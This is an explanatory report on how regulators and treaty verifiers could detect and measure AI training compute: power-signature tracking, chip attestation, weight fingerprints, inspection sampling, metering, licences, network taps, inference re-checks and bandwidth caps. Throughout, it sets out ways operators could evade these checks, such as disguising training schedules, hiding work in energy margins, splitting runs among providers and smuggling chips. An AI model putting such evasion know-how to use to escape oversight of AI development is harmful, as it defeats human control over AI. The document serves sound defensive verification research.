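Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of disguising the schedule, with 46 settings in all. The tracker detected at least 95% of windows in all but three settings. Two of those three added irregular idle time, which hid 12% of windows in one setting and 24% in the other. In measurements on a real A100, the setting that hid 12% made training take 4.8 times as long, and the one that hid 24% made it take 2.6 times as long.

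The other exception varied the amount of work in each training step. It hid 55% of windows without slowing the chips, and a variant tested separately hid 73%. But uneven steps make the model learn less from the same data. In tests that trained a real model with 30 million parameters, the first version needed 267% more computing than ordinary training to reach the same result, and the variant needed 93% more. If the 93% held for a frontier model, which nobody has tested, the developer in the opening example would need about 56,000 chips instead of 29,000.

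A false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent facility. The researchers therefore added a test that accumulates evidence across windows, and it raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. Within six hours, it detected every run that used the first version. Of the runs that used the variant, it detected 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would probably have escaped however long the verifier watched, because the evidence against them did not grow over time.

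These results make a good case for trying the method at a real facility. The simulated inference is the weakest part of the evidence because the researchers have not compared it with measurements from working servers. Some real inference may well run in regular cycles too, for example when a company processes a large batch of documents or uses a group of servers only to read prompts. In a related test, three other classifiers flagged five kinds of non-training load with training-like cycles at least 97% of the time.

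The simulations also left out large energy stores, which could smooth the load before it reached the meter. A company might install one simply to protect the grid. The verifier could place a meter between the store and the chips, but that might require equipment inside the racks. The simulations did not include training without synchronised steps, or reinforcement learning in which most of the chips generate answers.

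### Can energy use reveal hidden computing?

The rhythm indicates that training is probably taking place, but not how large the run is. Total energy use could in principle help estimate its size, since every operation takes energy. A companion paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), calculates how much undeclared work an operator could hide from a verifier with a perfect power meter.

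But the energy per operation varies. On an A100 it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), mainly because of the number format. Even within one 16-bit format, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, mostly because some numbers take more energy to multiply than others. An operator could therefore do its declared work at the lower energy per operation, let the verifier assume the higher figure, and use the energy difference for hidden work.

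Let h be the declared work as a share of what the machine could do in the whole period. The hidden work, measured on the same scale, cannot exceed either of two limits:

energy limit = h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26

time limit = (1 − h) × 2

The 0.51 is the lowest measured energy of a hidden operation, in picojoules, and the 0.26 allows for uncertainty about the chip's idle power. The 2 is there because hidden work in an 8-bit format can run at twice the speed of the declared work. More declared work makes it easier to hide other work from the power meter but leaves less time to run it. The power and time limits are equal when the declared share, h, is 0.42, and both then allow hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. Above that share, the power meter adds nothing to what the verifier could work out from the number of chips and the hours.

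This is a theoretical worst case, and perhaps no real schedule can reach it. But the researchers also ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy, one with hidden work and one without. The hidden work reached 41% of the machine's capacity.

The worst case shrinks as the verifier learns more. Each row of the table adds a condition to the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
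|---|---|
| Energy use and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| How much energy the declared work takes when rerun on the verifier's own chips at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| That any hidden work resembles two tested language-model computations | 0.071 |
| That the chip stayed in use throughout | 0.059 |

The second row depends on knowing the clock speed of the operator's chips, and there is no ready method for checking it. Without that check, the limit stays at about 1. The third row makes such a large difference because the figure of 0.51 picojoules came from multiplying zeros, which does no useful work. Real language-model computations use about five times as much energy per operation. All the measurements came from single A100s and used the chip's own energy counter, and the researchers give no figure for a whole facility. For now, the number of chips multiplied by the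 hours is a firmer ceiling on a job than the electricity it uses.

### Jobs split between providers

Records from one cluster are incomplete if the job also ran somewhere else. In finance, structuring means breaking a large payment into smaller ones to avoid a reporting rule. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, apply the term to computing. A developer could partly train a model at one provider and then continue at another. It could also train at several providers at once and combine the model updates from each. A provider can fairly easily spot a job spread across its own data centres, but it cannot see what the customer does elsewhere.

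Seferis and Fist propose that providers verify their customers' identities and report large jobs to a central body, using codes instead of names. Software would first flag any job that exceeded a limit on total operations, operations per second or network speed. For a legal threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, they suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10<sup>24</sup>, so that a job containing only 1% of a run that size would still be flagged. The software would then add together each customer's consecutive jobs, and simultaneous jobs that exchanged large amounts of data. If the total crossed the legal threshold, or the combined speed was high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years, someone would investigate.

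That speed limit is quite low, since only about 2,600 H100s could complete 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in three years at the rate used in the opening calculation. It would therefore flag a start-up that rented 5,000 chips purely for inference. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect few companies to operate at this scale, but enough companies may run large inference services to make false alarms common.

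Rahman and Tajdari argue that the defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. This seems too strong, since the first filter depends mainly on how much hardware a customer rents, which a disguise does not reduce. But disguises would make it harder for investigators to find out which of the flagged customers were training.

A more basic weakness is that the software adds up jobs by customer, so it depends on recognising the same customer at every provider. Heim and colleagues warn that AI-generated identity documents could make this harder. The proposal also assumes that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training and that they will share their reports, across borders if necessary. It rests on reasoning, and the researchers have not tested it on real records.

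Splitting a run among providers is most useful to developers whose runs are slightly above a threshold, because it becomes less practical as the run grows. To keep every piece below 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a run of 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would need only two providers, but a run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need more than ten, each with a great deal of spare capacity.

### Training across distant sites

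Using several sites at the same time is harder than using them one after another because the sites have to exchange data. The gradients of Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, take up about 810 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. If two sites exchanged them after every 6.2-second training step, the connection would have to carry about a terabit per second in each direction.

Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before sharing an update. Seferis and Fist cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that reduced communication about 500-fold with little loss of performance. In the Llama example, the sites would then exchange 810 gigabytes about every 52 minutes, an average of roughly 2 gigabits per second. An ordinary commercial connection can carry that, but the total is more than 20 terabytes a day, sent at regular intervals, so a provider that monitored external traffic should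 notice it.

Those experiments used four groups of eight H100s and models of up to about a billion parameters. Later in 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using machines on three continents. It reported that the chips were in use 83% of the time, so slow connections wasted about a sixth of the computing. The run took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, which is less than a thousandth of 10<sup>26</sup>. These projects show that distance is not a fundamental barrier, but not that the method works equally well for a frontier model.

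Training that needed almost no communication would be the hardest to detect. Some models contain many specialised parts, called experts, and researchers have trained the experts separately and joined them at the end. Seferis and Fist say this is the one case that would defeat their method, because there would be too little traffic to connect the jobs. They note that nobody had shown this kind of training to work at the frontier.

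A government breaking a treaty would have more reason than a company to accept these inefficiencies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2024 that sites with about 5,000 chips each might jointly do a large training run. Six such sites could provide the 29,000 chips in the opening example. Each site would draw less than 10 megawatts and have about a twentieth of the computing speed above which Executive Order 14110 required companies to report a cluster. The report therefore recommended tracking the chips themselves, from the factory onwards, instead of relying on finding large data centres.

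### Who counts the FLOP?

Legal thresholds avoid the problem of defining a cluster because they apply to a model's training, wherever it takes place. The EU's threshold is 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and US state laws such as California's SB 53 use 10<sup>26</sup>. But regulators rely on the developer's own figure for the compute used, and Ansari found no independent check on whether a developer had disclosed all its relevant runs.

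Cloud records give only an upper limit on the compute used to train a model, so they cannot by themselves show that a declared figure is too low. A developer with 69 million chip-hours on its account might have trained one model of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP or twelve models each below the EU's threshold. To tell the difference, a regulator would need to know which jobs contributed to which model, which is recorded in the developer's own logs.

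The thresholds also become less selective over time. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months, so a threshold that at first applies only to the largest models soon applies to many more. Some researchers have recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>. The AI Act allows the threshold to change but has no formula for adjusting it automatically.

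## How could a chip report its own use so that outsiders can believe it?

A developer with something to hide could edit its own logs. A report from the chip would be better evidence, if the verifier could be sure that it came from a genuine chip and was unaltered. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs can already sign reports about their identity and software, but not yet about how much computing they have done.

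### Remote attestation step by step

In remote attestation, a chip signs messages with a private key that stays inside it. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures but cannot forge them. The manufacturer issues a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to one of its chips.

NVIDIA has published few details of how its GPUs do this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together the process on the H100 from patents, open-source code and experiments. Their account and NVIDIA's documentation give five steps:

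1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into tiny fuses on the chip. Only a small security processor on the chip can read it. The key that signs reports derives from identities built into the chip in this way.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) carries NVIDIA's signature. It also takes measurements of the firmware and settings. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original.
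3. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, called a nonce.
4. The chip puts the nonce and the measurements into a report and signs it.
5. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the certificates, which must lead back to NVIDIA. It then compares the measurements with the reference values that NVIDIA publishes for that version of the software.

Without the nonce, an operator could save a good report in January and send it again in June, after changing the firmware.

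Confidential computing on an H100 requires an Intel or AMD processor that runs the customer's software in a protected area, and the verifier needs signed reports from both the GPU and the processor. Intel offers a service that checks the two reports together for the H100 and the newer B200 (Intel, 2026).

### What a valid signature leaves unproved

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists what a verifier can learn from the GPU's report: the GPU's model, its unique identifier, its driver and firmware versions, whether debugging tools were on, and whether the measurements matched. The list doesn't include how many operations the chip has performed or for which job. It also omits the chip's location, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. A smuggled chip could therefore pass every check even weeks into an undeclared training run.

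The processor's report also includes a measurement of the software loaded at launch, which could include a training program, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, that were building on this to create a credible record of how a model was trained. In EQTY Lab's version, the hardware keys authenticate the software first loaded and any code or data the developer adds later. An auditor with the full logs could then confirm which program ran on which data.

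Such a record is good evidence that a declared job took place, but no evidence that it was the only one, because the developer could run an undeclared job on other chips, or on the same chips the following week with ordinary software.

The verifier also has to trust NVIDIA. Matching measurements show that the firmware is the version NVIDIA released, but not that it is free of flaws or back doors. Gu and colleagues found that most of the system is closed to outside inspection, which would be hard for a rival government to accept. NVIDIA does not claim that its design can withstand an owner who opens the chip package with laboratory equipment.

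### How much a usage report discloses

O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three kinds of report that a chip could sign about its use. Each gives the verifier more information than the one above it in the table, but is harder to produce.

| Kind of report | Example | What it discloses about the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | The chip performed 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP in September | How much computing it did, and when |
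| Workload classification | Most of that work was training | What stage its projects have reached |
| Detailed workload verification | The training data contained nothing from a list of banned material | Possibly only the answer, but the checking software must read the data |

Compute accounting is the easiest to build and the least intrusive, although it could still reveal when a company began a very large run, which a competitor would like to know. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests combining the reports from many chips into a single statement that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP. The verifier would learn that the developer had stayed below the threshold, but not by how much.

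Workload classification would have the same errors as the classifiers described earlier. A signature prevents the operator from forging a chip's counters, but an operator who disguises the job itself can still mislead a classifier with genuine counters.

Detailed verification could in theory reveal the least information, because the checking program could run inside the protected area and release only a yes or no. But in 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that nobody could yet do this without looking at the customer's code or data.

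### Fingerprints of a model in training

Shavit proposed a way to get detailed evidence while keeping the customer's code and data private. Firmware would pause a chip at random moments, about once every ten days in the paper's example, and copy the model's weights from the chip's memory to the owner's storage. The firmware would keep only a hash of the copy, in memory that the owner cannot change. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew it could load harmless weights beforehand.

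Even one shard of a large model contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on the data and settings of the whole training run, so the shard can serve as a fingerprint of that run.

The developer would keep a training transcript of the settings, the random seed, the data in the order used, and regular saved copies of the model. If an inspector found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce the matching shard and a transcript of the training that produced it. The verifier would then rerun a few short stretches of the training on a cluster both sides trusted and check that the results were close to the saved copies. A genuine transcript would show how much computing the run had used and whether its data and methods followed the rules.

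A developer might try to pass off one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To prevent this, Shavit would require every run to start from random weights that anyone could regenerate from a short seed. Developers could also log a hash of their data and settings before training, before they could know which weights the chip would record. Logging data in advance works poorly for reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own data during training.

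The transcript check is the least certain part of the scheme. Researchers have fooled related methods, and Shavit left designing a provably secure one to future work. The firmware would also have to find the weights in memory, since different programs store them in different places.

### Why 300 inspections can be enough

One fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so inspectors can examine a random sample of chips. Suppose the run used a share f of all the chips on a register. The chance that a randomly chosen chip took no part is 1 − f, and the chance that none of s chosen chips took part is (1 − f)<sup>s</sup>. Therefore:

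chance of catching the run = 1 − (1 − f)<sup>s</sup>

If a run used 1% of the chips, 300 inspections would catch it about 95% of the time. Achieving the same detection rate would take 29 inspections for a run on 10% of the chips and about 3,000 for a run on 0.1%.

The total number of chips matters only because it affects the share. The 29,000-chip run in the earlier example would use 1% of a register of 2.9 million chips, and inspectors would need to examine only about one registered chip in 10,000.

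Shavit's full formula allows for chips that took part but recorded no fingerprint. If chips record one fingerprint every ten days on average, about 5% would have recorded none after 30 days. That lowers the chance of detection with 300 inspections only slightly, from 95% to 94%. A more important limitation is that early fingerprints prove little, because the developer could have stopped before reaching the legal limit. Shavit's calculation therefore guarantees detection only for runs that reach twice the limit, though a verifier could correct for this by entering half the limit instead.

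Small runs in a large stock of chips are much harder to catch. Shavit imagined a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a verifier who wanted a 90% chance of catching any run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP within 30 days. Such a run could use as few as one chip in 7,800. The verifier would need about 232,000 inspections a year, or 232 inspectors examining 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

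These figures assume that the verifier chooses the chips at random and that the operator has to produce the ones chosen. If the operator could offer substitutes, or declare incriminating chips lost, the formula would no longer apply. Inspectors would therefore check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and investigate any large losses.

The figures also assume a complete register. If half the 29,000 chips were missing, the share would fall to 0.5% and the chance of detection to 78%. If all of them were missing, no number of inspections would find the run. Shavit proposed recording chips as they left the factory, which seemed practical because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make advanced chips in 2023. But hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by then, many without the necessary security features. The parties would also have to agree on which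 chips to register. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers only AI accelerators and leaves open whether someone could use consumer graphics cards to break an agreement.

### Three ways to count operations on the chip

Compute metering would directly count the work each chip has done. Ansari compares three designs and concludes that metering still needs research and development.

The cheapest option is to use the performance counters already in an H100. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined owner, because the counters were made for debugging and firmware can access them. It might be good enough for a domestic regulator working with cooperative cloud providers.

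*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each would control a simple but essential piece of circuitry, such as a switch that directs data left or right, and would count down as that circuitry worked. An owner who wanted to escape the limit would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block counts only the operations of its own circuit, so using the counts for metering would still require working out how they relate to FLOP.

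The third design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), puts the accelerator in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler chip called a guarantee processor. In the version that Petrie and Aarne favour, everything entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor. This processor could take its count from the accelerator's own counters, the instructions sent to the accelerator or its power use. It could also repeat a small sample of the calculations to check that the accelerator had done what its owner declared. Its design would be public so that rival governments could look for back doors.

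Petrie and Aarne suggest building the guarantee processor into the network card, which outside companies can replace without redesigning the GPU. A network card can read the GPU's memory directly, but it does not handle the NVLink traffic inside a rack.

| Design | Stated overhead | Main weakness | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing counters | Little new hardware | Firmware can access them | No separate estimate |
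| Security blocks | About 0.5% of an H100's area for 10,000 blocks | No protective barrier around the blocks | No separate estimate, but requires a new chip |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Encryption equal to about 0.5% of an H100's computing power for traffic to the rest of the machine, or 3% for NVLink | One component to defeat | 2–4 years if it fits existing systems easily; 3.7–7.9 years if built into new chips |

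The longer flexHEG estimate is one to four years to change the leading chip designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace the old ones in frontier work. For on-chip mechanisms in general, Ansari cites a CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years for widespread use. By that estimate, if chip makers began at the end of 2026, metering built into new chips would come into widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

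That is later than Petrie and Aarne hoped. In April 2025 they wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, and they outlined a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million. The prototype they mention measures only power use, so it is far from the full design.

### From chip reports to a job's total

Even with a perfect meter on every chip, the verifier would need to know which chips' counts to add together. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an operator could, for example, give honest figures for 1,000 chips and leave out 9,000 others that worked on the same job.

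Attestation today covers only small groups of GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) describes protected groups of up to eight NVIDIA B300s, so Ansari's April 2026 statement that confidential computing did not yet support several GPUs working together is out of date. A customer can check the state of the GPUs and the health of the links between them, but cannot yet verify the software that sets up the switches or the routes it has programmed. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes signed reports from newer network cards and switches, which could help fill this gap. A run on 29,000 chips would still require a verifier to connect more than 3,600 groups of eight.

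Petrie and Aarne propose doing this with encryption. The developer would declare which devices would communicate, and each guarantee processor would encrypt its data so that only those devices could read it. An undeclared chip could not join the job because it could not read the data. However, O'Gara and colleagues note that a few compromised devices could still carry gradients between clusters that appeared to be separate.

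The verifier must also avoid counting the same work twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends its result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends the result back. If B labelled the result with a single total of 3,000, A would add its own 2,000 again and arrive at 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne solve this with a ledger that has a separate entry for each chip. Every chip starts with its memory wiped, a new identity number and a count of zero. Whenever a chip sends data, it attaches its whole ledger. The receiving chip adds any entries it lacks and, where both ledgers list the same chip, keeps the higher count. In the example, B would return the entries "A: 2,000" and "B: 1,000", and A would not count its own 2,000 again. When the developer exports the finished model, the sum of the entries gives the job's total.

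This works only if every chip has a unique identity. If two chips shared one, the ledger would keep the higher of their counts and lose the other. The ledger takes up about 30 megabytes for a million chips and less than one megabyte for 29,000. That is small compared with an exchange of gradients, but not compared with the shorter messages that chips also send, so one device might have to keep the ledger for a whole group.

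The ledger would also cover reinforcement learning. Chips that only generate answers would send their counts, along with the answers, to the chips that update the model, so the total would include their work.

The total could still be too high or too low. It includes all the work that could have influenced the model, so a chip that had spent a week on something else would add that week's operations unless the operator restarted it first. The total could also miss work whose results a chip never sends, such as failed attempts at a problem.

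Data from outside the cluster is a more serious gap. A developer could save a partly trained model, restart the chips and load the model again as if it were ordinary data with no training history. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne would require either an auditor's approval for large amounts of incoming data or proof that the data had existed for some time. They calculate that with a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP per run and a three-month delay on unapproved data, reaching 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months. The delay would also hold up honest developers who wanted to train on new data that an auditor had not approved.

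### From reports to licences

A meter can also enforce a limit if the chip stops when the count reaches a set number. Petrie's security blocks do this with a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip is switched on. Each block generates a random number, which the owner passes to the authority that issues licences. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Every operation uses one unit, and when none are left, the block stops the circuitry it controls.

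This reverses the roles in attestation, because the chip issues the challenge and the authority signs the reply. The random number again prevents anyone from reusing an old reply. The authority does not need to locate a chip or signal it to stop, because a chip without a new licence stops by itself. An owner whose chips have no internet connection could carry the numbers and licences on a storage device.

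A less secure version might be possible much sooner. In an earlier proposal, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie estimated that a firmware update could let existing chips support licences within a year if they had three common security features, which the H100 appears to have. RAND's version would cut an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it. But *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) repeated the judgement that such enforcement mechanisms were still mostly policy proposals, not designs that an engineer could build.

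An allowance for each chip does not by itself limit the size of a job, because a job can be spread across many chips. An allowance of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would last an H100 about 29 days at the rate of useful work assumed earlier. But 100,000 chips, each with that allowance, could together complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP without a renewal. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set the quotas and decide on renewals. To limit large runs without stopping large inference services, that body would need to know which chips were working together and on what. Petrie and Aarne suggest renewing licences only after auditors have received evidence that the chips' recent use followed the rules.

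If a licence lasts three months, an operator can ignore a new rule for up to three months. If it lasts a day, a short interruption at the licensing authority could stop legitimate work. Petrie therefore recommends licences that last long enough, perhaps several days, for the authority to restore contact by another route.

Anyone who stole the authority's signing key could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips that depended on it. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several countries, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several independent parties to sign each licence. Joint signing would make theft harder, but the signatories could also block a renewal by refusing to sign, so the choice of signatories would determine who could shut the chips down.

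## Can a declared job be checked without trusting the chip?

A signed report is only as trustworthy as the chip that produced it and the company that designed the chip. Governments that distrust that company could instead have the operator declare what its chips ran and have a verifier test the declaration with equipment outside the chips. An operator might declare, for example, that 10,000 accelerators spent September answering customers' questions with a particular model. Checking a sample of the answers is fairly easy, but showing that the chips did nothing else that month is much harder.

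### Six layers of evidence

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent sources of evidence, or "layers". They are intended for agreements between states about jobs that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of what the chip ran | The verifier may not trust the chip's supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
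| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips or servers | Nobody has a complete method for analysing the samples |
| Analogue sensors, with re-running of declared work | Power and other readings to compare with the declared work | Imprecise, and requires computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Depends on how many staff know and how loyal they are |
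| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the operator's help | Other countries cannot easily check it |

In principle, any one of these layers could verify an agreement on its own if it were complete, so the others would still work if one failed. But some methods are useful only in combination. Sensors can indicate how hard the chips worked but not whether the declaration is true, and re-running declared work can confirm it but can't reveal a job the operator left out. Baker and colleagues therefore put these two methods in the same layer.

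Taps and sensors also reveal nothing about a data centre that the verifier doesn't know exists. Baker and colleagues would address this by tracking chips from the factory onwards or relying on operating licences, both described earlier.

The three layers that rely on people are the quickest to set up, and they help protect the technical ones. To defeat a tap, an operator would need engineers to find a flaw and technicians to tamper with the equipment, and any of them might report it. The published credits for GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively. Baker and colleagues warn that this protection may weaken as AI takes over more of the engineering.

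### Recording the traffic

A network tap copies or records data as it passes along a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would tap every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device would hash each piece of data and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator would store the data.

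Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. The operator could not substitute other data, because the hash would not match. The sampling formula is the same as for inspecting chips. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it, however much traffic there was.

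Neither side would have to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, would give the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The operator could then recompute the hashes and check that nothing else was leaking out. To prevent leaks in the other direction, the device would rewrite the parts of each data packet where an operator could hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

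These taps are meant to keep a model trained in secret from leaving the building, but they would not stop the training itself.

Taps inside the cluster could observe the training itself, but they are harder to build. A link between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes per second, which would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only samples. Links between individual chips are faster still, and their designs are often proprietary. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to show from such samples that a cluster ran only the declared program. Cankaya's research note *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* raises a more basic uncertainty about whether the light in these links would need amplifying after a splitter divided it.

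Encryption can also make a tap useless. A tap at the edge of the data centre can avoid this by sitting behind the point where incoming traffic is decrypted. If the internal links are encrypted too, the tap can hash the encrypted data, and the operator can keep the keys for later checks. Inside the cluster, confidential computing may encrypt the traffic between chips, so one of the six layers can interfere with another. Baker and colleagues suggest either releasing the keys only to computers that the operator supervises, or not using confidential computing during normal work.

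### Why the same job gives different results

If the verifier reruns the declared model on the same prompt and compares the answers, even an honest operator might fail the test. Computers round numbers after each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same model on the same prompt produced 80 different answers, even though the model always picked the token it rated most likely.

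Most services add some randomness to the choice of token, which makes comparison harder still. Karvonen and colleagues deal with this by having both sides use the same random seed. The model gives every possible next token a score, and the software picks the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × random noise

Temperature is a setting that controls how varied the answers are. With the same seed, the verifier generates the same noise, so only a difference in the scores can change the choice. The verifier then works out how far the operator's token fell short of its own:

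gap = total for the verifier's token − total for the operator's token

The gap is zero if they chose the same token, which happened more than 98% of the time. It is usually small if rounding changed the choice between tokens with nearly equal scores, and tends to be larger if the operator used a different model or different settings. The verifier averages the gap over many tokens before deciding.

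In one test, the operator secretly ran a cheaper version of the model, with its weights rounded to 4 bits. After 300 tokens, the method could distinguish this version from the genuine one with an AUC above 0.999, which means that a random sample from the rounded model looked more suspicious than one from the genuine model more than 99.9% of the time. A variant that compares compressed copies of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens, but it can't distinguish text the model generated from text it only processed as input.

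The method works less well if the verifier and the operator use different hardware. With a mixture of A100 and H200 chips, the differences between honest runs of one model were large enough to make a small change in sampling temperature hard to detect. A verifier would therefore want the same type of chip as the operator.

Checking an answer takes less computing than generating it because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them at once instead of one by one. This is typically three to five times as efficient, so checking 1% of an operator's output would take about 0.2% to 0.3% of the computing that produced all of it. A zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing its contents, would remove the need for a trusted computer. But for one 13-billion-parameter model, the proof for a 2,000-token answer would take about 41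 days.

### Re-running part of a training run

Rounding differences also affect Shavit's transcript check, in which the verifier repeats short stretches of a training run. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) measured how far the recomputed parameters differed from the expected values. The errors were small in every configuration but grew with the number of layers and steps recomputed at once. Shorter stretches gave more accurate checks but required the operator to compute hashes more often, which slowed training.

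A result that the verifier can reproduce may still be fake. Baker and colleagues point out that an operator could try to assemble a record that passes the test without doing the declared training, for example by joining pieces of different runs. Like Shavit, they would require random starting weights. They would also require a random data order and test whether each saved copy of the model had memorised the data it had just seen. Researchers have tried these defences in only a few experiments. A random data order is impossible in reinforcement learning, because much of the data does not exist in advance.

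The operator will not want to hand over its model or its customers' conversations for these checks. Baker and colleagues therefore propose running them in a small trusted cluster. The verifier would supply and secure the computers, while the operator would control the room and everything that left it, perhaps allowing only a "pass" or "fail". No such facility yet exists for rival states. It would probably need the same kind of chips as the operator uses, which the verifier might suspect of containing a back door. Imitating those chips in software on other hardware would cost about 10,000 times as much, according to one expert Baker and colleagues interviewed.

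### Was there time for another job?

Re-running confirms the declared jobs, and the verifier can then ask whether they account for all the available chip time. One of Baker and colleagues' methods uses this formula:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (a chip's peak operations per hour × assumed efficiency)

Suppose 10,000 H100s run for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. An honest operator running them at 40% of their top speed would declare about 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If the verifier assumes 50% of top speed, which good training runs commonly achieve, the declared work would take only 5.8 million chip-hours. The other 1.4 million, a fifth of the total, could have been used for a secret job of about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. The verifier cannot tell such a job apart from ordinary inefficiency. Kimpson and colleagues showed that a power meter helps little unless the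 verifier also knows a good deal about the declared work.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier could also look for hidden work by filling most of a cluster's memory with data and asking for it back. For example, if a declared model takes up 16 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte chip, the verifier could send 60 gigabytes of random numbers. A chip that was also holding another large model would have no room for them. The numbers would have to be random so that the operator could not compress them, and the chip would have to return them faster than it could fetch them from somewhere else.

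A memory check would show only what was in memory at the moment of the check. It would also interrupt the service, because an inference server normally uses its spare memory for conversations in progress. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya therefore treats memory checks as an optional addition to network taps, along with wiping the memory to remove anything the operator had left there.

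### Links too slow for training

A verifier could limit how fast data moves instead of inspecting it. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. One seals a fixed group of chips into a pod with fast links inside and very slow links to the outside. The other sets an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth. The aim is to let operators use each pod to answer questions but not combine many pods to train a model.

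The limit works because pods training one model have to exchange gradients, while a pod doing inference only receives and sends text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates the difference for Llama 3.1 405B, using pods of 128 H100s.

| Traffic in each direction, per pod | Rate |
|---|---|
| Training, with gradients exchanged at every step | 131 gigabytes per second |
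| Training, with gradients compressed 100-fold and exchanged 100 times less often | 13.1 megabytes per second |
| Proposed limit | 125 kilobytes per second |
| Inference | 85 kilobytes per second |

Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Low-communication training reduces the ratio to about 150, although the report's figure is the product of savings from separate experiments. The proposed limit would still slow such training about 100-fold. Splitting the model's layers among the pods avoids exchanging gradients, but even with 100-fold compression, this approach would process only about 1,250 tokens per second, roughly 2,000 times slower than Llama's actual training.

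Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested the idea on two servers with two A100s each. Training sent one to three gigabytes per second between the servers, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Generating an image every two seconds produced bursts of 700 kilobytes per second, close to the one-megabyte limit they proposed. Generating video used less bandwidth because each clip took so long to compute.

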